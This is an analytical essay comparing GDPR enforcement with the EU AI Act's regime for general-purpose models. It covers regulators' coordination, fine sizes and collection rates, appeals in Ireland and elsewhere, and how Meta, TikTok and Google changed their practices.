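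It also makes the charge of general leniency harder to defend today. *Explaining one-stop-shop* (Rijo, 2026) puts Dublin's share of GDPR fines at 66%. This must be a share of their total value, because the Irish Commission issues few fines. In 2025 it imposed four, worth €531 million in total, while German authorities imposed 499, worth €48 million.

Zhou is therefore right that the design allowed one cautious regulator to set the starting point for most cases against US platforms. The same design let the other regulators overrule it, and the available evidence suggests that this worked, although it added months and led to more litigation. But it could not make the Irish Commission investigate faster, and those investigations took up most of the time in the slowest cases.

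### What a single enforcer changes

The AI Act removes this procedure for general-purpose models. The European Commission does not need other regulators' agreement to fine a provider, and a developer cannot change its regulator by moving its European office from Dublin to Paris. Regulators also no longer have to pass complaints between countries. The Commission has opened a public tool for reporting suspected breaches in areas that only the AI Office supervises, in addition to the channel for downstream providers, according to an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

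The drawback is that no other regulator can force the AI Office to make a tougher decision. If national authorities think a proposed fine is too small, they can only criticise it. The Court of Justice can increase, reduce or cancel a fine, but the developer is the party most likely to appeal, and it will not ask for an increase.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models also have no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 66, so a national regulator could not use them to suspend a model on its own territory. It would have to persuade the European Commission to act.

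Under the GDPR, a few determined regulators could raise a fine by objecting to it, whereas the size of every AI Act fine on a model developer will depend on the European Commission's own judgement and its willingness to defend a large fine in court.

### Where several regulators remain

Zhou expects the GDPR's problems to recur under the AI Act because the law still relies heavily on national authorities. That concern applies mainly to AI systems, such as recruitment tools, and less to models. The problem would also take a different form, because national authorities supervising systems have no one-stop-shop, and each can act against a system on its own market. If another country objects to the measure, the European Commission decides whether it was justified under Articles 79 and 81 of the Act.

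Many countries were late in preparing for this work. They had until 2 August 2025 to tell the European Commission which authority would be their single point of contact but, according to a European Parliament briefing, only eight had done so by March 2026. The delay to the high-risk rules gives the others time to catch up.

These gaps affect frontier developers mostly through their customers, because the AI Office supervises the developers' own chatbots. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model answers to national authorities, and may need information from the model's developer to satisfy them. Uneven national enforcement could therefore lead customers in different countries to request different documentation, but the developer would not face 27 different interpretations of the model rules.

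Data protection authorities are a more direct source of overlap, because the GDPR still applies to any personal data that a developer uses to train or run a model. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI under that law from 2021 to 2025, including its work on companies' legal basis for using data and on the protection of children. The Commission's open inquiry into Google's model shows that the one-stop-shop can still put it in charge of a case about a frontier model.

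Two regulators can therefore investigate the same model for different reasons. For example, the AI Office might accept a developer's summary of its training data, while a data protection authority finds that the developer had no legal basis for using some of that data. Those findings would be compatible, but the developer would face two sets of questions and two possible fines. The regulators' demands could conflict if the AI Office wanted a developer to keep detailed records for investigating incidents and a data protection authority wanted it to delete personal data in them.

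The AI Act does little to prevent such clashes. According to Mazur's *The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime*, no provision of the Act directly ensures that data protection authorities and the AI Office notify each other when they open a case about a general-purpose model. Mazur, a legal scholar, recommends making this notification mandatory. Otherwise, cooperation may depend on the EU's general principle of sincere cooperation, which requires its institutions and member states to assist each other, and on how the Court of Justice interprets it.

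Notification would be an easy improvement, but it would not settle disagreements, because neither the AI Office nor the European Data Protection Board can overrule the other. The Board and the European Commission have been working on joint guidelines about how the two laws fit together, which they plan to publish in 2026. These should reduce conflicts over interpretation, but they will not decide who acts first in a particular case. Cian O'Brien, a deputy commissioner at the Irish regulator, also named guidance, cooperation and court judgments as the keys to consistency (Figueiredo, 2026, *AI Act alignment will require lessons learned from GDPR, Irish regulator says*).

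Overlap could be greatest for a developer with no office in the EU. It would deal only with the AI Office on the AI Act's rules for models, but it could face separate GDPR cases in several countries because it would have no lead data protection authority. In 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) extended its ChatGPT taskforce to cover generative AI, so that authorities could share information about investigations of companies without a European establishment. The EDPB describes the taskforce as a platform for exchanging information and coordinating public statements, so each authority can still reach its own decision.

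## How large are the fines, and are they paid?

European regulators had imposed about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, and most of that is unpaid. Ireland imposed more than half of the total and had collected only 0.5% of its fines by April. The platforms it fined can afford to pay and have subsidiaries in Dublin, so the main obstacle is the Irish rule that an appeal blocks collection. Different rules will apply to fines under the AI Act.

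### A few companies account for most of the total

The €7.1 billion figure comes from DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), which covers the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the UK. Nine of the ten largest fines went to big technology companies. Ireland imposed €4.04 billion, or 57% of the total. France came second with €1.1 billion and Luxembourg third with €747 million, nearly all of it a single fine on Amazon.

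The *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026), from another law firm, CMS, puts total fines at only €6.11 billion by March 2026. Much of the difference is probably Amazon's fine, which a Luxembourg court annulled that month and CMS no longer ranks among the ten largest. Ireland accounts for 66% of the CMS total.

CMS puts the average fine at €2.28 million, but a few very large fines raise that average. Irish fines on Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp come to €2.85 billion, about 40% of DLA Piper's total for all of Europe.

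Two large fines, Ireland's on Google and the Dutch authority's €825 million fine on Uber, came after both counts. The Uber fine is the second-largest GDPR fine still standing. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, CNIL. The three Uber fines total €1.125 billion.

### Ireland has collected about €20 million

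The Data Protection Commission's list of fines also gives the status of each one. In April 2026 it showed very different collection rates for platforms and for Irish organisations:

| Defendants | Fines | Imposed | Collected | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large platforms | 13 | €4,035 million | €17.45 million | 0.4% |
| Irish organisations | 22 | €3.3 million | €2.6 million | 79% |

The regulator had collected 19 of the 22 fines on Irish organisations. The only platform fines it had collected were €17 million from Meta and €450,000 from Twitter. In November 2023 it told the news agency AFP that Meta had paid none of the €2 billion in fines issued since September 2022 (Prothom Alo's *How big tech generated billions in fines, then didn’t pay them*). All of those fines were still under appeal in April 2026.

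Irish law explains the gap. A fine becomes payable only once a court has confirmed it, and what happens next depends on whether the company appeals:

- The company has 28 days to appeal, under section 142 of Ireland's Data Protection Act (Better Regulation's *Appeal against administrative fine*).
- If it does not appeal, the regulator asks the Circuit Court to confirm the fine. The court must do so unless it "sees good reason not to", according to section 143 in Revised Acts' *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018). The regulator then sends a payment notice, and the company has another 28 days to pay.
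- If it does appeal, the regulator cannot collect anything until the appeal is over. The High Court hears appeals against fines above €75,000 and can confirm the fine, annul it or set a different one.

Appealing can therefore be worthwhile even for a company that expects to lose. At 3% interest, keeping €1.2 billion for three years is worth about €110 million, before subtracting legal costs and any interest a court might add.

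The appeals are also broad. In LinkedIn's case, the High Court held in 2026 that it has a "wholly untrammelled" power to decide what outcome is just and appropriate and can admit new evidence and arguments, Irish Legal News reported. A company that also wants to contest the finding that it broke the law needs a separate appeal under another section of the Act. A judge may therefore have to re-examine much of an inquiry that took the regulator years.

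Platforms have paid only the fines they did not challenge. In late 2022 the Circuit Court confirmed Meta's €17 million fine and five other uncontested fines (Irish Examiner's *Data watchdog to collect nearly €18m in GDPR-related fines*). It had also confirmed Twitter's fine (Digital Watch's *Irish DPC confirms €450,000 fine against Twitter*).

The size of a fine does not fully explain whether a company appeals. WhatsApp appealed against a fine of only €5.5 million, but the decision imposing it rejected the company's legal basis for using some of its customers' data, so WhatsApp probably had more at stake than the money.

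Even uncontested fines can take a while to collect. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that the regulator imposed €652 million in fines in 2024 and gives €582,500 as the amount paid. That sum equals the total of three older fines, on the Department of Health, the clinic group Centric Health and a care provider. The oldest dates from December 2022, so it seems to have taken more than a year to collect.

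The regulator told the newspaper that it considers none of the fines uncollectable. That is plausible, because no large platform has escaped payment by lacking assets in Ireland. The regulator also said that many of the fines depended on WhatsApp's case in the EU courts. When the High Court paused Meta's appeal against its €265 million fine until that case was decided, the judge noted that the fine had no legal effect in the meantime (Business Post's *Meta’s €265 million DPC fine appeal adjourned until EU court WhatsApp decision*). The Court of Appeal overturned the pause in March 2025 (The Irish Times' *Meta challenge over €265m fines must go ahead, Court of Appeal rules*, 2025).

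The collection rate could rise quickly now that the EU's highest court has ruled on WhatsApp's right to sue. If TikTok paid its €530 million fine, that alone would raise the amount Ireland has collected from €20 million to €550 million. In late September 2026, The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) still put the total paid at barely €20 million, out of about €4.5 billion.

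### Amazon's fine in Luxembourg

Amazon currently owes nothing on what was for a time the largest GDPR fine. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined the company €746 million in July 2021 for how it used personal data to target advertising. A lower court upheld the decision in March 2025, but the higher Administrative Court annulled it on 12 March 2026.

The higher court agreed that Amazon had broken the law and objected to how the CNPD had arrived at the fine. Paperjam (2026), a Luxembourg business magazine, describes two flaws:

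- The CNPD had not examined whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice made this a condition for any GDPR fine in December 2023, more than two years after the CNPD's decision.
- The CNPD had imposed a fine almost automatically after finding the breaches, without properly considering whether other measures would have been more suitable.

The court sent the case back to the CNPD, which has to justify a penalty again. In August 2026, five years after the original decision, the regulator's president, Tine Larsen, said it was preparing a new decision with the other EU authorities, but that it was too early to say when it would come or what it would contain (RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026)).

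The first flaw should be easier to avoid under the AI Act, which expressly requires the European Commission to find intent or negligence before it fines a model provider. The AI Office can collect evidence of either from the start. The second flaw suggests that fines should not be the default response to a breach, particularly when an order might be enough.

### France

French fines are hard to compare with Irish ones because many rest on laws other than the GDPR. France's regulator, the CNIL, imposed €486.8 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures*. Google's €325 million fine that September came under French rules on cookies and marketing, according to the EDPB's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails*. A €150 million fine on the company behind the fashion retailer Shein also concerned tracking without valid consent. The two fines make up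 98% of the year's total.

In France, an appeal against a CNIL fine to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, does not suspend payment unless a judge orders a suspension. The state collects these fines in the same way as other debts owed to it. Appeals can also be quick. The Conseil d'État upheld a €50 million GDPR fine on Google in June 2020, 17 months after the CNIL imposed it.

The CNIL's totals count fines imposed rather than money received, so they cannot be used to compare France's collection rate with Ireland's. But the French rules show that the GDPR does not cause the Irish delay. The GDPR leaves these procedures to national law, and Ireland chose one that favours the company.

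### How close do the largest fines come to the legal maximum?

The GDPR's 4% cap applies to a company's turnover in the previous financial year. Meta reported revenue of $116.6 billion for 2022. For 2025, Google's parent Alphabet reported about $403 billion and Uber about $52 billion. TikTok's owner ByteDance is a private company, but press reports put its 2024 revenue at about $155 billion. At average exchange rates for those years, the fines compare with turnover as follows:

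| Fine | Amount | Group turnover | Share of turnover | 4% cap | Share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (2023) | €1.2 billion | €111 billion | 1.1% | €4.4 billion | 27% |
| TikTok (2025) | €530 million | €143 billion | 0.37% | €5.7 billion | 9.2% |
| Google (2026) | €403 million | €356 billion | 0.11% | €14.2 billion | 2.8% |
| Uber (2026) | €825 million | €46 billion | 1.8% | €1.8 billion | 45% |

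The three Irish fines range from 3% to 27% of the maximum. Google's fine equals about ten hours of Alphabet's revenue, and Meta's record fine equals about four days of Meta's revenue. The Dutch authority's fine on Uber was proportionally larger, at six and a half days of revenue.

The table suggests that regulators do not scale fines in proportion to turnover. Alphabet's revenue was more than seven times Uber's, but its fine was half as large. Alphabet does earn much of its money from businesses that had little to do with the location settings at issue. A fine well below the cap is also not necessarily too lenient, because the cap is meant for the worst cases.

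### What would the same shares mean under the AI Act?

Under the AI Act's 3% cap, the maximum fine for a developer with an annual revenue of €50 billion would be:

€50 billion × 3% = €1.5 billion

Multiplying that maximum by the shares of the cap in the GDPR cases gives a range of possible fines:

| Benchmark | Calculation | Fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | €1.5 billion × 2.8% | €42 million | 0.08% |
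| TikTok | €1.5 billion × 9.2% | €138 million | 0.28% |
| Meta | €1.5 billion × 27% | €405 million | 0.81% |
| Uber | €1.5 billion × 45% | €675 million | 1.35% |

The highest of these results is 16 times the lowest, so the likely fine is hard to estimate from the cap alone. Meta's case may be the best guide for a serious breach. The European Commission's 2017 competition fine over Google's shopping service was about 2.5% of Google's annual turnover, according to The Independent. The cap in competition cases is 10%, so that fine was about a quarter of the maximum, close to Meta's 27%. A first fine for a late or incomplete answer to a request for information would probably be much lower, even though the same cap applies.

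A developer's structure could matter too. A developer that earns nearly all its revenue from AI models resembles Uber, since the breach would concern its main business. Google's models are part of a much larger company, for which the AI Act's cap would be about €10.7 billion. If Google were fined 2.8% of that cap, the same share as in its location case, it would pay €300 million, or about seven hours of Alphabet's revenue.

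The AI Act also bases its cap on the previous year's turnover, which favours developers that are growing fast. If a developer's revenue rose from €10 billion to €40 billion in a year, the maximum fine would be 3% of the lower figure, or €300 million, which is 0.75% of its current revenue.

### Why AI Act fines may be collected sooner

The European Commission's fines on model providers will be enforceable without a court confirming them, because Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives that force to Commission decisions that order a company to pay money. A national authority only has to verify that the decision is authentic, and enforcement then follows that country's civil procedure.

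Under Article 278 of the treaty, an appeal to the EU courts does not suspend the decision it challenges, though the court can order a suspension if circumstances require it. The company has to ask for one and show that the matter is urgent, which is difficult for a rich company that can get its money back if it wins.

A company that appeals against a Commission fine usually pays provisionally or provides a bank guarantee, which protects the EU if the company later cannot or will not pay. The company therefore has cash tied up or pays bank fees during the appeal, whereas in an Irish appeal it keeps the whole sum until the case is decided.

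These rules do not shorten the litigation. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over Android in July 2018, and a court later reduced the fine to €4.1 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in July 2026, eight years after the Commission's decision (Stanciuc 2026, *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine*). Alphabet states in its annual reports that it had provided bank guarantees in place of cash, so the money was secure throughout, although the Commission could not spend it.

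If a company wins in court, the Commission must repay any provisional payment with interest. Intel paid a €1.06 billion competition fine in 2009 and got the money back in 2022 after the EU's General Court annulled most of the decision. The risk of repayment gives the Commission a reason to build its cases carefully, which could slow its first AI Act decisions.

The AI Act's main advantage is therefore that a large developer with European subsidiaries would probably have to pay or provide a guarantee within months of being fined. The treaty helps much less against a developer with no assets in the EU, because member states enforce fines through their own procedures.

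### Do the fines deter?

*The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms* (Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, 2023) is an event study that compared fined companies' share returns after a fine was announced with the returns that general market movements would predict. It found that the shares did about 1% worse than predicted, on average, in the three days after the announcement. In almost all cases the loss in market value was much larger than the fine.

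For a company worth €1 trillion, a 1% fall would be a loss of €10 billion, about eight times Meta's record fine. But large platforms may not feel that much pressure. A single company's share price often moves by 1% on an ordinary day, so the effect is visible only as an average over many companies. A three-day window is also too short to show whether the loss lasted. Investors may be reacting to possible lawsuits or forced changes to the business as well as to the fine.

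The direct cost to the platforms is small. Meta reported about $950 billion in revenue from 2018 to 2025, and paying all its Irish fines in full would take about a third of one percent of that.

Most of Meta's repeat fines concern conduct that began before it had received any large fine, so they are weak evidence that deterrence has failed. Ireland's health service is a better example. It paid a €65,000 fine that the regulator had imposed in 2020. In 2023 intruders got into disused hospitals where it was still storing patients' paper records. The regulator fined it €645,000 in August 2026 and treated its similar past infringements as an aggravating factor (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Paying the earlier fine had not solved the problem, although a publicly funded health service may respond to fines differently from a company with shareholders.

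Amazon, by contrast, changed its practice while its fine was still under appeal. By the time of its final hearing in Luxembourg, the company had stopped relying on its own "legitimate interest" to target advertising and was asking users for consent. CNPD (2026) called this proof that its main regulatory action had "borne fruit". The decision that imposed the fine had also ordered Amazon to comply, with a penalty of €746,000 for each day of delay.

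## Did the platforms change what they do?

GDPR enforcement changed what large platforms told their users and, more slowly, which settings they offered. It rarely ended a practice that earned a platform money. Amazon now asks its European users for consent, but nobody outside the company can easily tell how much less data it uses as a result.

It helps to separate three kinds of change, because they cost a company different amounts and outsiders can check them to different degrees:

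- **Documents and notices:** privacy policies, contracts, internal assessments and the legal ground a company claims for using data. Anyone can read the public ones, and a regulator can demand the rest.
- **Product design:** buttons, defaults, deletion settings and where a company stores data. Users and researchers can test much of this for themselves.
- **Business practice:** which data a company collects, combines and sends abroad, and how it makes money from them. Checking this usually requires access to the company's own systems.

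### Meta's legal ground for targeted advertising

Meta has claimed three different legal grounds for targeted advertising since 2018. Only the last one gave users a real decision to make.

| From | Legal ground | What European users saw |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Contract | New terms to accept, with no way to refuse targeted ads altogether |
| April 2023 | Legitimate interest | A form for objecting to some targeting |
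| November 2023 | Consent | A choice between full tracking and a monthly fee for no ads |
| November 2024 | Consent | The same first choice, then "less personalised ads" as a second step for people who had chosen ads |
| January 2026 | Consent | The same two steps, with a misleading screen between them removed |

Meta switched its legal basis for personalized advertising from contract to legitimate interest after the Irish decisions that the European Data Protection Board had forced through in December 2022. The switch changed the legal justification but not the practice itself. Meta said in a blog post that the decisions "do not prevent personalized advertising on our platform" and concerned only the legal basis for it.

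Meta relied on legitimate interest for seven months. In July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that legitimate interest could not justify Meta's personalised advertising without consent, and Norway's regulator imposed a temporary ban with daily fines. The Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) on 27 October. Three days later Meta announced the paid subscription, at €9.99 a month on the web.

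BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) instead attributes the subscription mainly to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, which was about to take effect. The dates fit both explanations. The competition law better explains the later versions, because Meta made the changes of June 2025 and January 2026 after the European Commission had ruled against the original subscription model and while it was threatening further penalties.

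In the November 2024 version, users first chose between paying and seeing ads. A message then told them they were "all set", although the choice of less personalised ads was still to come. BEUC infers from this design that a vast majority of users highly likely never reached that choice, but it had no usage figures. This may explain why the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) described the choice due in January 2026 as the first of its kind on Meta's networks, even though a version of it had existed for more than a year.

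BEUC acknowledges that removing the "all set" screen was an improvement. Its remaining objections concern things anyone with an account can see:

- The less personalised option still comes in the second step, so people can pay to avoid ads without knowing that it exists.
- People who pick it get ad breaks that interrupt their browsing. Having less data does not make such breaks necessary.
- The new version probably carries over each user's previous setting, which for most people was full personalisation.
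- Meta describes the benefits of personalised ads without describing the tracking behind them.

BEUC coordinated complaints against Meta, so it is not a neutral judge of whether these features are illegal. Its description of the screens is still useful evidence, because it tested each version.

Meta's advertising business has not visibly suffered. Its annual reports put European revenue at about $27 billion in 2022 and $38 billion in 2024. Revenue might have grown faster without the changes, but targeted advertising in Europe remained profitable through five years of argument about its legal basis and the consent screen that followed. Meta has changed its practice to some degree for people who choose less personalised ads. BEUC suspects that Meta still processes more of their data than it needs to, but found the company's explanation too vague to be sure.

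### Meta's data transfers to the United States

In May 2023, the Irish Data Protection Commission ordered Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States under standard contractual clauses, model contract terms approved by the European Commission. It found that these clauses did not protect the data well enough from US intelligence agencies. Meta had five months to suspend the transfers and six to stop storing unlawfully transferred data in the United States.

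Meta never had to do either. On 10 July 2023, seven weeks after the Irish Commission announced the order, the European Commission adopted the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Under it, the European Commission accepts that data are adequately protected when sent to American companies that certify they follow certain privacy principles. Meta joined before the suspension was due to begin. It changed the legal instrument for its transfers, but Facebook and Instagram looked the same to users throughout.

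The US government made a real change. A presidential order of October 2022 limited intelligence agencies' access to Europeans' data and set up a court to hear complaints. Meta could not have done this itself, however large the fine. European court rulings, backed by the threat to stop data transfers, had helped persuade the US government to negotiate.

That protection is also fragile, since a president can revoke a presidential order. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He lost in September 2025 and appealed. If the framework fell, companies that rely on it would face the same problem again.

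Meta had warned investors for years that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it had no legal way to transfer data. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework provided one, so the warning was never tested.

### TikTok's data transfers to China

In TikTok's case the notice changed first, the engineering second and the transfers not at all, at least up to the summer of 2026.

The transfers consisted mainly of remote access. TikTok stored its European users' data outside China, but staff in China could open some of it. TikTok did not dispute this at the hearing described in The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026).

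TikTok's privacy policy did not name China until December 2022, more than a year into the Irish inquiry. The new version listed China among six countries whose staff had limited remote access. The regulator accepted that this fixed the notice, so its finding on that point covers only the period up to 1 December 2022. TikTok later argued in court that the law had never required it to name the country. According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), the judge disagreed and pointed out that the new policy showed how easily TikTok could name it.

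The engineering work, called Project Clover, includes European data centres, measures that hide users' identities from staff, and monitoring by an outside security company, NCC Group. TikTok estimated in court that the project would cost far more than obeying the suspension order, which suggests that the changes are more than cosmetic. But even with outside monitoring, the company's account of its own systems was unreliable. In 2025 TikTok disclosed that it had stored a limited amount of European data on servers in China, contradicting what it had told the regulator, as The Next Web reported. The Irish Commission opened a second inquiry that July.

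The order to suspend the transfers, issued on 30 April 2025, was due to take effect after six months. TikTok's appeal did not block the order automatically, as it did the fine, but the company persuaded a judge to suspend it. The case is worth following closely, because the judge's reasons could matter to any company that faces a costly order. They appear in the judgment of Mulcahy (2025), in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission*:

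1. TikTok had shown that compliance would probably be very expensive, and it would struggle to recover the money if it later won its appeal.
2. The regulator's findings covered transfers up to May 2023. It had not found a current breach.
3. It had found that TikTok failed to prove the data were safe in China, which is different from finding that they were unsafe. Nobody contested TikTok's evidence that the Chinese authorities had never asked for its European users' data.
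4. The inquiry had taken more than three and a half years, and the regulator had never used the GDPR's urgent procedure. A few more months would therefore add little risk.

The fourth reason should worry any slow regulator, since it turns the length of an inquiry into an argument for more delay.

Mulcahy let TikTok continue the practice for the time being, on two conditions. TikTok had to help get its appeal heard by March 2026, and it had to tell all its users about the decision in clear language.

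The Supreme Court dismissed the Irish Commission's appeal on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal*. The judges stressed that the wait for the High Court's main judgment would be short, RTÉ reported. Companies may find it harder to get a regulator's order paused in future. The law firm Matheson's *Raising the Bar* describes the ruling as confirming that they must first show a "strong case".

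According to Arthur Cox, the High Court's June 2026 judgment cancelled the orders to change TikTok's conduct because the regulator had made two mistakes. The regulator had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and it had concluded without explanation that Project Clover made no difference to the remedy.

The suspension order therefore never took effect. At the end of June, the Irish Commission was still deciding whether to pursue new sanctions, and the transfers could continue in the meantime, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026).

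Both mistakes concern the remedy, and the second is hard to avoid in a long case. TikTok kept improving its safeguards during the inquiry, so the regulator had to justify an order for 2025 with findings about 2020 to 2023. An AI developer can change a model's safeguards in weeks. The AI Office would need to explain why the latest version still needed the measure it wanted, or risk losing in the same way.

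The developer would face a somewhat stricter test for suspension, because EU courts would apply their own. In a case that Mulcahy discussed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, Amazon convinced the EU court that it faced serious and irreparable harm. The court still refused to suspend Amazon's obligations, because suspension could delay the law's aims for years. Mulcahy thought that TikTok would have passed the EU test too, so a developer with good evidence of its losses would have some chance.

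### Google's location settings and cookie buttons

Google made its main changes to how it handles location data long before the Irish decision of September 2026. In 2019 it let users have their location and activity records deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months. In 2020 it made deletion after 18 months the default for new accounts. In late 2023 it announced that it would move Timeline, the map of where a user has been, from its servers to the user's own device.

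These changes affected practice as well as wording. The Irish regulator found that Google had kept location data for longer than necessary, which "aggravated this loss of control" (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Automatic deletion directly addresses that problem, and Google cannot use or hand over a map that exists only on someone's phone. Google's defence that the case concerns old policies therefore has some force on retention.

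It is less clear that the GDPR caused the changes. The Associated Press revealed in August 2018, three months before the European consumer groups complained, that Google stored some locations even after users had switched Location History off. American states also investigated, and 40 of them settled with Google for $391.5 million in 2022. Moving Timeline onto phones also freed Google from American police demands for lists of everyone near a crime scene. The Irish decision came too late to have caused the changes, though the complaint and the open inquiry may have added pressure.

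Google's change to its cookie buttons is much easier to trace to enforcement. In January 2022 the French CNIL said that visitors to Google's search page and YouTube could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. It gave Google three months to fix this, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it was late. In April Google introduced a "Reject all" button beside "Accept all", starting with YouTube in France and then extending it across Europe.

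The order worked quickly because it concerned one screen, anyone could check the result, and the daily penalty made waiting expensive. The CNIL was also applying French cookie rules, so it did not have to wait for Ireland's regulator.

Google did not fix its consent practices everywhere. After a complaint in August 2022, the CNIL inspected Gmail and the Google account sign-up process and found that Google was placing cookies there without free and informed consent (EDPB's *French SA*). The CNIL's earlier action had corrected only the screens it covered, so the regulator had to open a new case.

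### What researchers measured across the web

The four histories involve unusually powerful companies under unusually close scrutiny. Studies of thousands of websites and apps better show the law's ordinary effect. They find a similar pattern, in which notices changed most, design changes were poor, and data collection fell modestly.

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2019) tracked 6,579 popular websites in the 28 countries then in the EU from December 2017 to October 2018. Of the sites that already had a privacy policy, 72.6% updated it around the time the GDPR took effect in May 2018. By then, 62.1% of all the sites showed a cookie notice, up 16 percentage points from January. The improvement slowed noticeably after May.

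Many of the new consent notices were poor. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the consent designs of 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met a minimal reading of the law. In the paper's experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the size of the effect suggests why French regulators cared about Google's button and why Meta's second step matters.

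Refusing consent does not always work either. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) tested 560 European websites and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. On 27 sites, the banner recorded consent after the user had explicitly refused.

Tracking fell, but mostly for a short time. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 websites. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15% fewer of them for EU visitors. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018. Only the drop in the use of advertising companies lasted. Regulators were watching those companies most closely, which suggests that expected enforcement made the difference. Websites were also more likely to drop small suppliers, so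 Google and Facebook gained relative share.

Two studies looked at the data themselves:

- Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, used records from a company that tracks visitors to travel websites. The number of consumers it could observe fell by about 12.5%. Those who remained were easier to follow over time, which partly made up for the loss.
- Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, compared the cloud computing records of European firms with those of similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing 26% less data than they would otherwise have stored.

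The 26% fall is the best evidence that the law changed business practice, because it was a fall in the data firms kept and it lasted at least two years. But the study covers ordinary firms that rent cloud storage. It cannot show what large platforms did, because they run their own data centres.

Companies' handling of access requests, the subject of Meta's Hive case, improved least. Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020), in *How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?*, posed as ordinary users and requested their personal data from the makers of 225 apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. The makers fulfilled 15% to 53% of requests, depending on the round, and the rate fell between the GDPR's start and the end of the study. Answering a request properly takes work each time, and a company that ignores one person's email runs little risk.

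### Worldwide changes and Europe-only changes

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world without other countries' agreement. Companies may apply the EU's rules everywhere because one standard is cheaper than several, or other governments may copy the law. Whether a company applies the rules everywhere depends on how easily it can split its product by region.

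Online services are easy to split, and the platforms often did so:

| Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Google's automatic deletion of location data | Worldwide |
| Google's "Reject all" button | Europe |
| Meta's subscription without ads | EU and nearby countries, with a British version from 2025 |
| TikTok's Project Clover | Europe |

Google's deletion setting became available worldwide, but it also addressed complaints from American users and officials. The other three changes mainly addressed European demands. They either cost money directly or made it easier to refuse tracking, and they applied only in or near Europe.

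Companies' responses in 2018 varied too. Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights, such as seeing and deleting one's data, to its customers worldwide. Facebook offered some of its new privacy controls globally but moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one, as Reuters reported that April. Those users could no longer claim European protection through a contract with the Irish company.

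The GDPR had some spillover effects among smaller companies. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that even sites the law didn't cover reduced their contacts with outside technology companies. Their measurements end six months after the law took effect, so they don't show whether the reduction lasted.

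General-purpose models are harder to vary by region than cookie banners. Training a model is very expensive, and a developer will not usually train a separate one for Europe. Rules about training and testing could therefore affect the model that everyone uses. But a developer can switch a filter or feature on for European users alone, so rules about what the finished product may do might not change it elsewhere.

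### Did companies comply only on paper?

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman argues that companies can show compliance with privacy law without much change in how their engineers work. The law leaves its broad terms for companies to interpret, and they give the job to compliance staff, lawyers and software vendors, who produce policies, checklists and records. Regulators and courts may then accept these documents as proof of compliance. The argument describes Meta's switch from contract to legitimate interest well, and it fits the rush of new privacy policies in May 2018.

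The other side points to the staff and procedures that companies added because of the law. The IAPP estimated that about 500,000 European organisations had registered a data protection officer within a year of the GDPR's start. Each now had someone whose job included questioning new products. Companies also had to assess risky projects in advance, which sometimes delayed products.

Facebook delayed the EU launch of its dating service by eight months because it had not given the Irish Data Protection Commission a risk assessment. It had planned to launch Facebook Dating on 13 February 2020 and told the regulator ten days beforehand. Officials went to Facebook's Dublin office and collected documents. Facebook then postponed the launch and released the service in Europe that October.

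The TikTok judgment also suggests that paperwork matters. The High Court held that the Irish Commission could examine the company's own assessment, find a gap in it and conclude that the company had broken the law, as Arthur Cox explains. The Commission did not have to prove what Chinese law allowed. This increases the risk for a company that treats its documents as a formality, and it spares the regulator an investigation it may lack the expertise to carry out.

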